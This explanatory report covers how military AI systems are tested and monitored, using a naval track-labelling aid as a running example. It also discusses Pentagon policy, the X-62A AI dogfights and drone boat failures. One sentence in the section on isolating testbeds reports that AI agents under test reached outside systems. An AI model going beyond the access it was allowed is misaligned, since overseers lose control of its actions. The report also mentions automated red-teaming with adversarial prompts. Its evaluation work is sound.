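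In sequential tests, evidence accumulates from one check to the next, and the alarm level allows for repeated checking. One such test, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart from factory quality control, suits the ship. Testers keep a running score that starts at 1. A mistake is twice as likely at an error rate of 4% as at 2%, so each mistake doubles the score. A correct label is slightly less likely at 4% (96% against 98%), so each correct label multiplies the score by about 0.98. The score never goes below 1, so a long run of correct labels can't hide a later decline. If the alarm is set at 16, five mistakes within 38 consecutive tracks are enough to reach it.

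With that setting, an unchanged aid sets off a false alarm about once in 2,500 known tracks, or once in ten years at five tracks a week. An aid whose error rate has doubled sets off the alarm after about 260 tracks on average, or a year. If the testers lower the alarm level to 8, they detect the doubling after about 180 tracks but get a false alarm roughly every four years. They can check the score after every track without changing these figures, because the calculation already allows for it.

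The figures apply only if mistakes are independent. Five wrong labels on one foggy afternoon would raise the alarm even if the aid works as well as ever in clear weather. The alarm would still be useful, because it would prompt analysts to check how the aid performs in fog, but it would not be evidence that the aid has become worse everywhere.

A sequential test makes better use of scarce outcomes and controls false alarms, but it does not increase the number of outcomes. The navy could still use an aid for a year, which is a long time, before finding that it makes twice as many mistakes as believed.

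### Why ground truth is scarce in combat

Many tracks in combat vanish unidentified, as they do on patrol, and the fighting makes identification even harder. If the crew shoot at a track, they can't watch what it would have done next, and the wreckage may sink. Intelligence staff may identify it weeks later, or never, and they usually have more urgent work than scoring a labelling aid. The crew's own judgement is a poor substitute, because they may have accepted a wrong label and recorded it as correct.

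The tracks whose identity the crew later learn are also unrepresentative. Suppose a ship follows 900 easy tracks and 100 ambiguous ones, and the aid mislabels 1% of the easy tracks and 20% of the ambiguous ones. Its error rate across all 1,000 tracks is 2.9%. The crew later learn the identity of 450 easy tracks, mostly airliners on published routes, and of 5 ambiguous ones. Those 455 tracks would include 5.5 mistakes on average, an error rate of 1.2%.

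If a new enemy tactic then doubles the error rate on ambiguous tracks to 40%, the true error rate rises from 2.9% to 4.9%, but the rate among identified tracks rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. More data of the same kind does not help, because the missing cases are mostly the ones in which the aid fails. Testers can correct for this by giving the identified ambiguous tracks more weight, but with only five of them, one more or one fewer mistake would change the estimate greatly.

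The navy can improve this testing by picking some tracks at random each week and working hard to identify them, however ordinary or obscure they looked. It can also fly its own aircraft past the ship without telling the crew. Five such flights a week would double the supply of known tracks and cut the 78 weeks to 39, although the value of the results would depend on how well the flights imitated the enemy. Both methods take aircraft hours and staff time that commanders will want for other things, so the navy needs to plan and fund them before the aid enters service.

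### What input monitoring can replace

Testers can monitor inputs without knowing whether any label is right. They compare the speeds, heights, noise levels and other features of the tracks now reaching the aid with those of the baseline tracks. If 5% of baseline tracks were jammed and 40% are now, a sample of 100 current tracks will contain about 40 jammed ones instead of 5, and the change will be obvious within a day.

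When only the mix of familiar conditions changes and testers already know the error rate for each condition, input monitoring can replace much of the outcome monitoring. Testers can make a forecast like the 8.6% in the jamming example without waiting 13 weeks for outcomes.

If a new jammer produces unusual tracks, testers will learn from the alarm that the inputs have changed, but they will have to test the aid to find out how often it mislabels those tracks.

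Input monitoring can also miss a dangerous change. If enemy pilots start to fly at the heights and speeds of airliners, their tracks look just like the civilian tracks in the baseline, but the correct label for such tracks has changed. False alarms are also common. A holiday season may bring hundreds of extra light aircraft that the aid labels correctly, and the monitor will report a large but harmless change.

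Testers can also watch signals that need no ground truth: the share of tracks the aid labels hostile, how often the crew overrule it, and how often two versions disagree. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but a steady figure is weak reassurance. Crews may overrule the aid less often because it has improved, or because they have stopped checking.

### How reused test sets lose value

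A stored set of test tracks also becomes less informative each time developers use it. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions of the aid, all with a true error rate of 2%, and the navy scores each on the same 1,000 tracks. The versions will average about 20 mistakes each, but the counts will vary by chance, and the best version will probably make about 12. If the navy picks that version, it will put the error rate at 1.2%. This calculation treats the 20 scores as independent, but successive versions usually resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller. Developers can also unintentionally fit a model to a test set by keeping whichever changes raise the score.

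The Department of Defense manual addresses this by requiring separate data sets. Developers and testers share one test set so they can score the model consistently. Testers keep another, the independent test set, which developers never receive and which may not contain any example from the other sets. It should include conditions absent from the training data and grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

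Withheld tracks still lose value, though more slowly, because the contractor learns something about them from every reported score. The navy can limit how often the contractor submits versions, report only pass or fail, and retire tracks after a certain number of uses.

Test sets also go out of date. A set recorded in peacetime contains no examples of a jammer that the enemy introduced during the war. But if testers add new tracks, this year's score cannot be compared directly with last year's, because errors may have risen only because the test became harder. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed core of tracks for comparing versions, add a second part that is updated as the war changes, and report the two scores separately.

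### What the Pentagon requires

American policy already includes most of this cycle. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be tested and evaluated again if their operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The new tests must confirm that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. According to the department's guidebook, the review before fielding must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

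The directive's retesting rule begins with a change in the weapon. A frozen model that faces a new enemy tactic has not changed, and for that case Manual 5000.101 is more useful. The Department of Defense manual requires a programme to:

- write a monitoring plan that covers changes in the environment as well as in the design
- set the criteria that will trigger operational testing after fielding
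- list the measures that testers will need to evaluate again because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat
- state when, how and how often developers retrain each model, including during tests
- detect data drift in good time

The manual includes nearly every trigger in the table in some form, except elapsed time. It sets no maximum interval between tests, no number of cases and no error limit. Each programme manager develops the criteria for testing after fielding. This is sensible because a missile seeker and a supply forecast need different limits, but a programme could formally comply with criteria too loose ever to trigger a test. The manual also does not require anyone to calculate how long a given rise in errors would go undetected. Without that calculation, a programme could plan to "monitor performance" and still miss the rise for 78 weeks.

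The February 2025 guidebook has the same aim. It describes testing as a continuum, a "campaign of learning" that replaces separate events in a fixed order, and it includes continuous validation of fielded systems that learn. It also advises testers to keep a system's full reliability history, because errors in machine-learned outputs do not follow the failure patterns of equipment that wears out. But it has less authority than the manual. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks give detail on how to do it.

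The manual appears to remain in force as issued in December 2024. The Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025, which includes a section on Directive 3000.09. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) until test procedures for both mature. Its retesting requirements for the ship's relatively simple aid therefore do not apply to many of the systems most likely to change in service.

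### What the October 2026 review found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report is about the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy, a set of ethical principles and six tenets for putting them into practice. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. GAO looked at some of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

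GAO surveyed officials on ten projects. Three said they did not know if their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, as KJZZ reported in an NPR story on the review. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, which encourage monitoring.

An official who answered "don't know" may not have seen a plan that exists, and some of the projects were at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that most of those surveyed reported at least initial steps towards applying the tenets. The ten projects were not a random sample, so nobody can conclude that 30% of the 378 lack a monitoring plan. Even with a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

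The answers are still a bad sign. Before a system enters service, testers need to record a baseline, reserve test data and arrange to receive outcomes from the field, and the official in charge of a project should know whether anyone is doing this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, which may explain why projects treat them as optional. Manual 5000.101 does require a monitoring plan, but the survey answers don't show how many of the three projects fall under the manual.

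The Responsible AI Division, which should help such projects and whose task includes testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council through which parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO about problems in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

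GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, but neither step would by itself require a project to write a monitoring plan. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its recommendations. However, officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

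## What makes a testbed realistic enough

A navy can use a monitoring plan to decide when to retest, but every retest takes place in a testbed, and the navy wants to know the error rate at sea. No testbed copies the field exactly, but one is realistic enough for a given conclusion if its differences from the field do not change that conclusion.

Suppose the navy will accept the ship's learned aid if it mislabels no more than 2% of tracks. The testers' simulator leaves out sea clutter, the radar echoes from waves. They know from earlier comparisons that this makes simulated error rates 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points too low. If the aid mislabels 1.1% of simulated tracks, its rate at sea should be between 1.3% and 1.7%, so it passes. If it mislabels 1.6%, its rate at sea could be between 1.8% and 2.2%, so the same simulator is not realistic enough to show whether it passes.

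The simulator might still show whether version 2 is better than version 1, as long as clutter adds about the same number of mistakes to both. It would mislead the testers if version 2 relied on faint details of the radar signal that clutter hides.

More detail does not always make a testbed more realistic in this sense. Lifelike pictures of the sea add nothing when testing an aid that receives only speeds, heights and courses, but they matter a great deal for a drone that steers by camera.

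### Four kinds of fidelity

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, use "fidelity" for how accurately a model or test captures a system and its environment. For a military system, it helps to judge the fidelity of four things separately:

- physics: whether sensors, vehicles, weather and radio links behave as they do in the field
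- the operational profile: whether easy, hard and strange cases turn up as often as they will in use
- the enemy: whether the opponent has realistic equipment and a free choice of tactics
- the human users: whether ordinary crews operate the system, with their usual training, fatigue and other duties

High fidelity in one respect does not make up for low fidelity in another. An exercise with a real radar and real jammers has realistic physics, but if the jammers are on for only 5% of the tracks, it will hide the rise in errors calculated earlier for jamming. A tabletop game can include a clever opponent but lacks realistic physics. Human users are easy to overlook because the contractor's engineers are usually on hand and keen to help. These engineers know when to distrust the aid, so a trial in which they operate it may miss mistakes that an ordinary crew would make.

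### From recorded data to live trials

Testers can feed the system recorded sensor data or run it in a simulated world. They can also connect the real computer, and perhaps the real radar, to simulated signals, which engineers call hardware in the loop. In a mixed exercise, real vehicles and crews face simulated threats. In a live trial, almost everything is real, but nobody is killed.

| Level | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
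|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Errors on real sensor inputs | Little to replay, much to label | Whatever nobody recorded, and the effects of the system's own actions |
| Simulation | Behaviour in rare, dangerous or long situations | Much to build and validate, little per run | Whatever its builders left out |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, faulty connections, effects of the real processor | Scarce equipment, usually at real-time speed | Errors in the simulated signals, and often vibration and weather |
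| Mixed exercise | How real vehicles and crews respond to threats too scarce or dangerous to use live | Vehicle hours, crews, data links | How real sensors would see the simulated enemy |
| Live trial | Faults that nobody thought to model | The most per run, with some danger | Most rare events, and the enemy's real equipment and intentions |

Testers often start with the cheapest testbeds, and a system can fail badly even in those. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a trial of an experimental target-recognition program, which an Air Force general disclosed in 2021. The program had performed well in ideal conditions, when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead, and there were several missiles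 to find. The program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An operator told to double-check only uncertain results would have had little reason to question these.

The general, Daniel Simpson, blamed the training data. The usual remedy is to collect more, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly generate artificial images instead, so the program's performance depends on how realistic those images are.

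The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed in the trial, so it doesn't prove that the change of angle ruined the program, though people often cite it as proof. To separate the causes, testers would need to try all eight combinations of two sensors, two angles and one or several missiles. Simpson also didn't say how many images there were, so "about 25 percent" could rest on a dozen cases or thousands. A drop that large is still a good reason not to field the program for overhead images, and testers needed only data from a second sensor to find it.

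### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has taken AI for air combat through most of these levels. In August 2020 its Air Combat Evolution programme held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated one-on-one dogfights. The eight finalists' agents ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning, according to a finalist's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

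That result is good evidence about fights in that simulator but much weaker evidence about real ones. CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare* notes sceptics' objection that the trials used "perfect" data, whereas pilots must rely on what they and their sensors can detect. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The early simulations also omitted the aircraft's structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so an agent could win with a turn that would damage a real F-16. The programme added those limits before the live dogfights.

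In December 2022, four developers flew their AI agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot aboard. The aircraft was real, but the opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft first and saved a year or more by skipping that stage.

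In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, reports that pilots on early flights found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Because the software changed so much, results from the first flights are weak evidence about the version that fought in September.

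Public accounts disagree about how often the safety pilots stepped in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on military testing, as saying that many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation made test pilots switch off the autonomy and end the test. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, says the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over on the 21 earlier flights either, so earlier shut-offs don't seem to explain the disagreement. Perhaps the Air Force meant that no emergency forced the pilots to take over, while Wallin meant tests that they chose to end, but the published accounts don't settle this.

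Wallin's point matters even if such shut-offs are rare. An agent that wins 90% of simulated fights is much less useful if pilots switch it off in 4 fights out of 10. CNAS recommends that operators work with developers early, because novel tactics can improve a system's scores but make people reluctant to use it. DARPA has tried to measure pilots' trust directly by flying them in L-29 jet trainers, where cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses while an agent handled the dogfight.

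The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won the live dogfights. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, told reporters that its purpose was to show such agents can be tested safely. The flights are good evidence for that, at least with a safety pilot aboard and within tight limits. The Air Current notes that a separate safety system on the X-62A monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. The public results do not show how often an agent would win or make a dangerous mistake in war.

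The X-62A tests also left out much of what makes war difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the omissions as real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. DARPA is now working on some of these gaps. In July 2026, it announced flights of ordinary F-16s with a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors and lets a pilot hand control to an AI agent with a switch (DARPA, 2026). It plans to move on to tests with several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. James Valpiani, the programme manager at the time, said that many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war.

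### Validating a simulator

"Some differences" between simulation and flight is too vague a finding to show how far testers can trust a simulator. To find out, they should use the simulator to predict the results of a live trial. Before the trial, they should choose the live conditions, including some that nobody used to build or adjust the simulator, and write down the predicted error rates and how far the live rates can differ before the simulator fails the test.

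For the ship's aid, the comparison might look like this:

| Condition | Predicted error rate | Live tracks | Mistakes expected (95% range) | Mistakes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 200 | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| One jammer | 20% | 60 | 6 to 18 | 11 |
| Two jammers | 25% | 40 | 5 to 15 | 19 |

The simulator passes for clear tracks and for one jammer. It fails for two jammers, where the aid mislabelled almost half of the tracks, so the navy should not rely on the simulator for that condition. Even where the simulator passes, 11 mistakes in 60 tracks are compatible with a true error rate from about 10% to 30%, so this trial has not validated it for a decision that depends on whether the rate is 20% or 25%.

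The order matters because a simulator has many adjustable settings. After seeing the 19 mistakes, engineers could strengthen the simulated jammers until the aid mislabelled 47% of simulated tracks too. This change might make the simulator more realistic, or it might only fit those 40 tracks. To find out, they would need to predict the result of another trial and then run it.

Published claims about moving from simulation to flight rarely include such predictions. In *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, Lockheed Martin says that test pilot students flew its missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points on an aircraft and that the behaviour carried over well. It also says its engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in simulation and test updates within hours. This is useful for finding bugs, but recreating a flight afterwards is easier than predicting it.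 Aerospace America reports that people who worked on Have Remy, a 2025 project on the X-62A, also agreed that their method had transferred agents from simulation to real flight. Developers are well placed to judge this, but they also have an interest in a favourable answer.

### Combining results from several levels

Pooling simulated and live results can hide a higher error rate in the live trial when most of the results are simulated. Suppose the aid mislabels 3% of 10,000 simulated tracks. The navy also flies 200 live tracks, chosen at random from the same mix, and recreates each one in the simulator. The aid mislabels 10 of the live tracks (5%) and 7 of the recreated ones (3.5%). Pooling the 10,000 simulated tracks with the 200 live ones gives an error rate of 3.04%, almost the same as the 3% from the simulated tracks alone.

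It is better to use the matched tracks to measure the simulator's bias and then correct the large simulated sample:

3% + (5% − 3.5%) = 4.5%

If 6 tracks went wrong both live and in simulation, the standard error of this estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 using the live tracks alone. Adding the simulation therefore gives the navy roughly the precision of 370 live tracks from 200.

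The simulator improves the estimate only because the aid mostly fails on the same tracks in both settings. If the 10 live mistakes and the 7 simulated ones had no tracks in common, the standard error would rise to about 2.1 points, and the testers would do better to ignore the simulator. A simulator can therefore roughly reproduce the overall error rate and still be useless for this purpose.

Seif and colleagues suggest how an organisation could prepare for such comparisons. Developers would share summaries of their early tests, testers would document the fidelity of each model, and analysts would measure how the models differ and how this affects performance. They would then combine the evidence mathematically, including results from tests with different levels of access to the system's internals.

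The paper illustrates the first step with a program that finds people and vehicles in drone video. A map of the program's mistakes showed that most were near the edges of the picture. A contractor could share such a map without handing over its data, and testers would know to place more targets there. But the paper only proposes a framework and doesn't test whether it predicts performance in the field.

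### What the drone boats revealed

Live trials are worth their cost partly because they combine things that developers tested separately. In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The motionless boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed boats to shore until 9 the next morning. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

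Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that large exercises are the right place for faults to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also said it fixed this fault before testing resumed.

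Anduril has a point that a fault is much better in an exercise than in a battle. But in its reply Anduril did not answer the sailors' complaint that it had misguided the military. A cheaper test might also have found the fault first. If the boats reject a certain kind of input regardless of sea conditions, a hardware-in-the-loop test in a laboratory might reveal the fault. If the fault appears only when many boats share a network, an exercise with two real boats and 28 simulated ones might be enough, provided the simulated boats load the network as real ones do. The public reports don't give enough detail to tell.

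Other boat trials that year revealed faults in how people and machines worked together. In July one vessel stalled off California, and another hit it while officials were trying to fix the software, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* describes another trial, in which an accidental command led engineers to add a physical button to block such commands and to make the boats display their operating mode prominently. Tests in a simulator without real operators would probably not have revealed the need for that button.

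### An enemy who can change tactics

In a scripted exercise, the enemy aircraft fly planned routes and jam at planned times. This makes results easy to repeat and compare, but real opponents look for whatever works. To imitate them, testers can use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and can change its tactics as it learns.

Suppose a red team flies 12 approaches against the ship on the first day, and the aid mislabels one. The pilots notice that this aircraft was descending along an airline route. They try variations of the same approach on the second day, and by the third day the aid mislabels 9 out of 12. The navy has learned that a competent opponent can find this weakness in three days. It should not report a 75% error rate for hostile aircraft in general, because the pilots were looking for the worst case. The navy would have learned much less if an umpire had forbidden the pilots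 to repeat a successful trick in order to keep the exercise on schedule.

Finding no weakness is weaker evidence than finding one, because the red team may have had too little time, skill or information about the aid. Testers should record what the team knew and how many attempts it made. They can add any successful tactic to the stored tests, but they also need to let the team try again after the contractor fixes the weakness, because the fix may create another.

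The US Army planned to test its Next Generation Command and Control system in May 2026. Units would fight one another across southeastern Colorado with jamming and cyberattacks, and soldiers would run the system largely by themselves, according to The Washington Times (2026). This design makes both the enemy and the users more realistic, although soldiers from the same army will tend to think alike.

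Anduril's experience in Ukraine suggests how much a real enemy can add to testing. By the company's own account, summarised by Chomsky, its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war under electronic attack so intense that many drones had effective hit rates of only 10% to 15%. Anduril redesigned Ghost using feedback from Ukrainian units. The front line is the most realistic test, but ground truth is scarce there and people die when the system fails. John Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, has suggested training some people in ordinary units to test urgent updates, so that the updates don't always have to go back to a central facility.

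### The Pentagon's March 2026 request

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence started a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT, asking companies for an "evaluation harness", a common set of tools for testing AI from any vendor. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the harness must simulate operational stress and failing networks in a controlled, repeatable way.

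Network failures are a good choice for simulation. An AI agent that summarises sensor reports may work well with a full connection but present an old position as current when half the messages stop arriving. With a repeatable simulation, testers can give two vendors' agents exactly the same outage, which would be very hard to arrange in the field. The request also requires that experts be able to assess human workload and mission performance with people alone, AI alone and both together.

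The enemy gets less attention. The request quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) requires the harness to run automated red-teaming, including "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Automation lets testers try far more attacks than they could by hand, and some tools can adapt their attacks to the system's responses. But a tool that mostly replays known patterns will miss tactics that a new opponent invents. The harness could make routine tests more consistent, but the services would still need human red teams and live trials.

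CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that a lack of proper evaluation is the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. The request shows that officials see at least part of this problem. But it describes what they want to buy, so it doesn't show how well such a harness predicts performance in the field.

### What realism costs

Secrecy limits how realistic a testbed can be. A navy that switches on its best jammer in an open exercise may reveal to listeners how the jammer works. Data on an enemy's missile may come from a source that the navy can't expose to a contractor, while the contractor may treat its own training data as proprietary. Seif and colleagues describe both barriers. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly with shared models of enemy threats. This would avoid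 duplicated work, but an error in a shared model would affect every programme that used it, which makes it more important to check the model against live results.

Live weapons are also scarce. If a navy fires 12 missiles with a new learned seeker and all 12 hit, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 22%. The navy could collect more data on how well the seeker recognises targets by flying it many times on an aircraft without firing it. It could then use its few live shots mainly to check what those flights leave out, such as the shock of launch and the final seconds before impact.

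Rare events call for a different approach, because a longer live trial seldom helps. Suppose 1 track in 10,000 is an airliner that descends towards the ship with a failed transponder, the device that answers identity requests. A live trial of 1,000 ordinary tracks has only about a 10% chance of including one. In a simulator, testers can run 2,000 such descents. If the aid labels 300 of them hostile, the error rate for these cases is 15%, and the navy can expect

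15% × 1/10,000 = 1.5 such mistakes per 100,000 tracks

The 15% in the estimate comes from the simulator and the 1 in 10,000 comes from traffic records, and either figure could be badly wrong. The navy can check the 15% by flying a few of its own aircraft towards the ship with their transponders off.

Finally, testers have to isolate the testbed so that a failure does no harm outside it. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which agents under test reached outside systems. Isolation makes a test somewhat less realistic, because boats on an empty range meet no fishing fleet and an agent without outside connections can't show how it handles an ally's network. Testers can build copies of the outside systems, but the copies will lack some of the originals' faults and odd behaviour. For the naval agent that maintains a picture of the surrounding sea, a sensible compromise is to start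 with copies, then feed it live data through a link that physically cannot send anything back, and later allow two-way connections one at a time.

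## How to compare an AI system's errors with those of the existing system

A good testbed gives the navy an error rate for the learned aid, say 2%, but the navy still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Even for a system that can cause deaths, zero errors is an unworkable standard because no trial could show that the system meets it. A trial with n flawless tracks still leaves an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. If the navy rejects the aid, the operator and the old aid will also carry on labelling the ship's tracks. If they get 3% wrong, the ship will have more wrong labels than it would with the new aid.

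Existing systems make deadly errors too. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) mentions the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find possible targets in drone video and other data, was not involved in the strike.

The incumbent is a natural standard because it is what the navy will use if it turns the new aid down. Users will apply this standard anyway. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) expects them to judge an AI capability "in all cases" against how the system performed before it had AI. The result is a relative error rate, which compares the AI system's error rate with the incumbent's on the same task and in the same conditions. Here it is 2% against 3%, or two-thirds. (Whether a lower rate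 than the incumbent's is enough to justify using the aid is a separate matter.)

### Choosing the incumbent

The incumbent could mean the old aid alone, the operator alone, or the operator using the old aid. Suppose the navy tries all of these on the same 2,000 tracks, along with the new aid:

| Who labels the tracks | Mistakes in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Old aid alone | 120 |
| Operator alone | 100 |
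| Operator with old aid | 60 |
| New aid alone | 50 |
| Operator with new aid | 40 |

With the new aid, the navy would see mistakes fall by a third, from 60 to 40. A contractor could truthfully advertise that the new aid makes 58% fewer mistakes than the old one (50 against 120), but that figure compares the aids working alone, and neither works alone on this ship.

The gap comes from what the operator does. With the old aid, the operator corrects 80 of its 120 mistakes but overrules 20 correct labels, which leaves 60 errors. With the new aid, the operator corrects 20 of 50 mistakes and overrules 10 correct labels, which leaves 40. The new aid's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, or the operator may have begun to trust the aid and check less.

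A more accurate algorithm can make a human-machine team less accurate. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) compares an algorithm that is 95% reliable, but whose mistakes people struggle to correct, with one that is 90% reliable but works better with its users. If operators corrected a fifth of the first algorithm's mistakes and seven-tenths of the second's, 4% of the first's answers would still be wrong, but only 3% of the second's. These correction rates are invented for illustration, and the paper gives no data to support its example. It also notes that many systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, though testers seldom check that this works, and that people sometimes overrule a machine that was right.

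The comparison should therefore use the AI the way its users will use it in practice, which may differ from the instructions in the manual. Kraus quotes an officer who described quickly approving a Maven algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the ship's crew did the same with every label, the navy would be comparing 60 mistakes with 50, and half of the improvement would be gone.

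The National Academies' study distinguishes three levels of AI: one element of a larger system, such as a target detector; a stand-alone system; and a "joint cognitive system", in which a person and machines do together what neither could do alone. Comparing an element with a person, or a person and machine with a machine alone, mixes these levels. For example, a detector that outperforms a trained analyst on still pictures does better at only one part of the analyst's job.

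Sometimes there is no single existing system to compare against. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven's software has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Testers would need to find out which of those systems did each task and how well. Nobody did some of the tasks, because there was too much video to watch, so the baseline for those tasks is no false alarms and a 100% miss rate.

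The trial should also be fair to the existing system. If operators get two weeks of training on the new aid beforehand, they should get a refresher on the old one. Otherwise the trial partly measures the effect of the training, which the navy could provide without buying the new aid.

### A paired trial

In a paired trial, both systems handle the same cases. For the ship, testers replay each of the 2,000 tracks to an operator with the old aid and to an operator with the new one, and score both labels against the same ground truth:

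| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,920 | 20 |
| Incumbent wrong | 40 | 20 |

The incumbent makes 60 mistakes and the new system 40, and 20 of these are on the same tracks. The 1,920 tracks that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong don't favour either system. The difference comes entirely from the 60 tracks on which only one of them was right:

(40 − 20) / 2,000 = 1.0 percentage point

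The standard error is

√[40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/2,000] / 2,000 ≈ 0.39 points

so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 0.24 to 1.76 points. The new system is probably better, although the improvement could be quite small.

If the testers ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of tracks, the standard error would be

√(0.03 × 0.97/2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.49 points

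and the interval would run from 0.03 to 1.97, which barely excludes zero. Some sets of tracks are harder than others, and with separate sets the testers can't tell a better system from an easier set. To match the precision of the paired trial they would need about 6,500 tracks instead of 2,000. The advantage depends on the two systems finding the same tracks difficult. If they had made no mistakes in common, pairing would have gained the navy nothing.

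Pairing is straightforward for software, but an operator who has labelled a track once may remember it. Testers can therefore divide the tracks in half. One group of operators labels half A with the old aid and half B with the new one, and another group labels half A with the new aid and half B with the old one. Some operators in each group should start with the new aid, so that tiredness doesn't count against whichever aid comes last.

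Test participants are also scarce. Helmer and colleagues say that testers can get tens of participants at best for most systems, whereas AI needs a great many test cases. Suppose each of 20 pairs of operators handles 100 of the tracks, and the new aid helps some pairs more than others, so results within a pair have a correlation of 0.02. Even this small correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, and the navy can no longer be confident that the new system is better. Recruiting more operators would help more than giving the same ones more tracks.

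Imagining how AI would have handled a famous failure is no substitute for this comparison. After the Kabul strike, one member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians it killed would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Kraus reports that another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told the journalist Katrina Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

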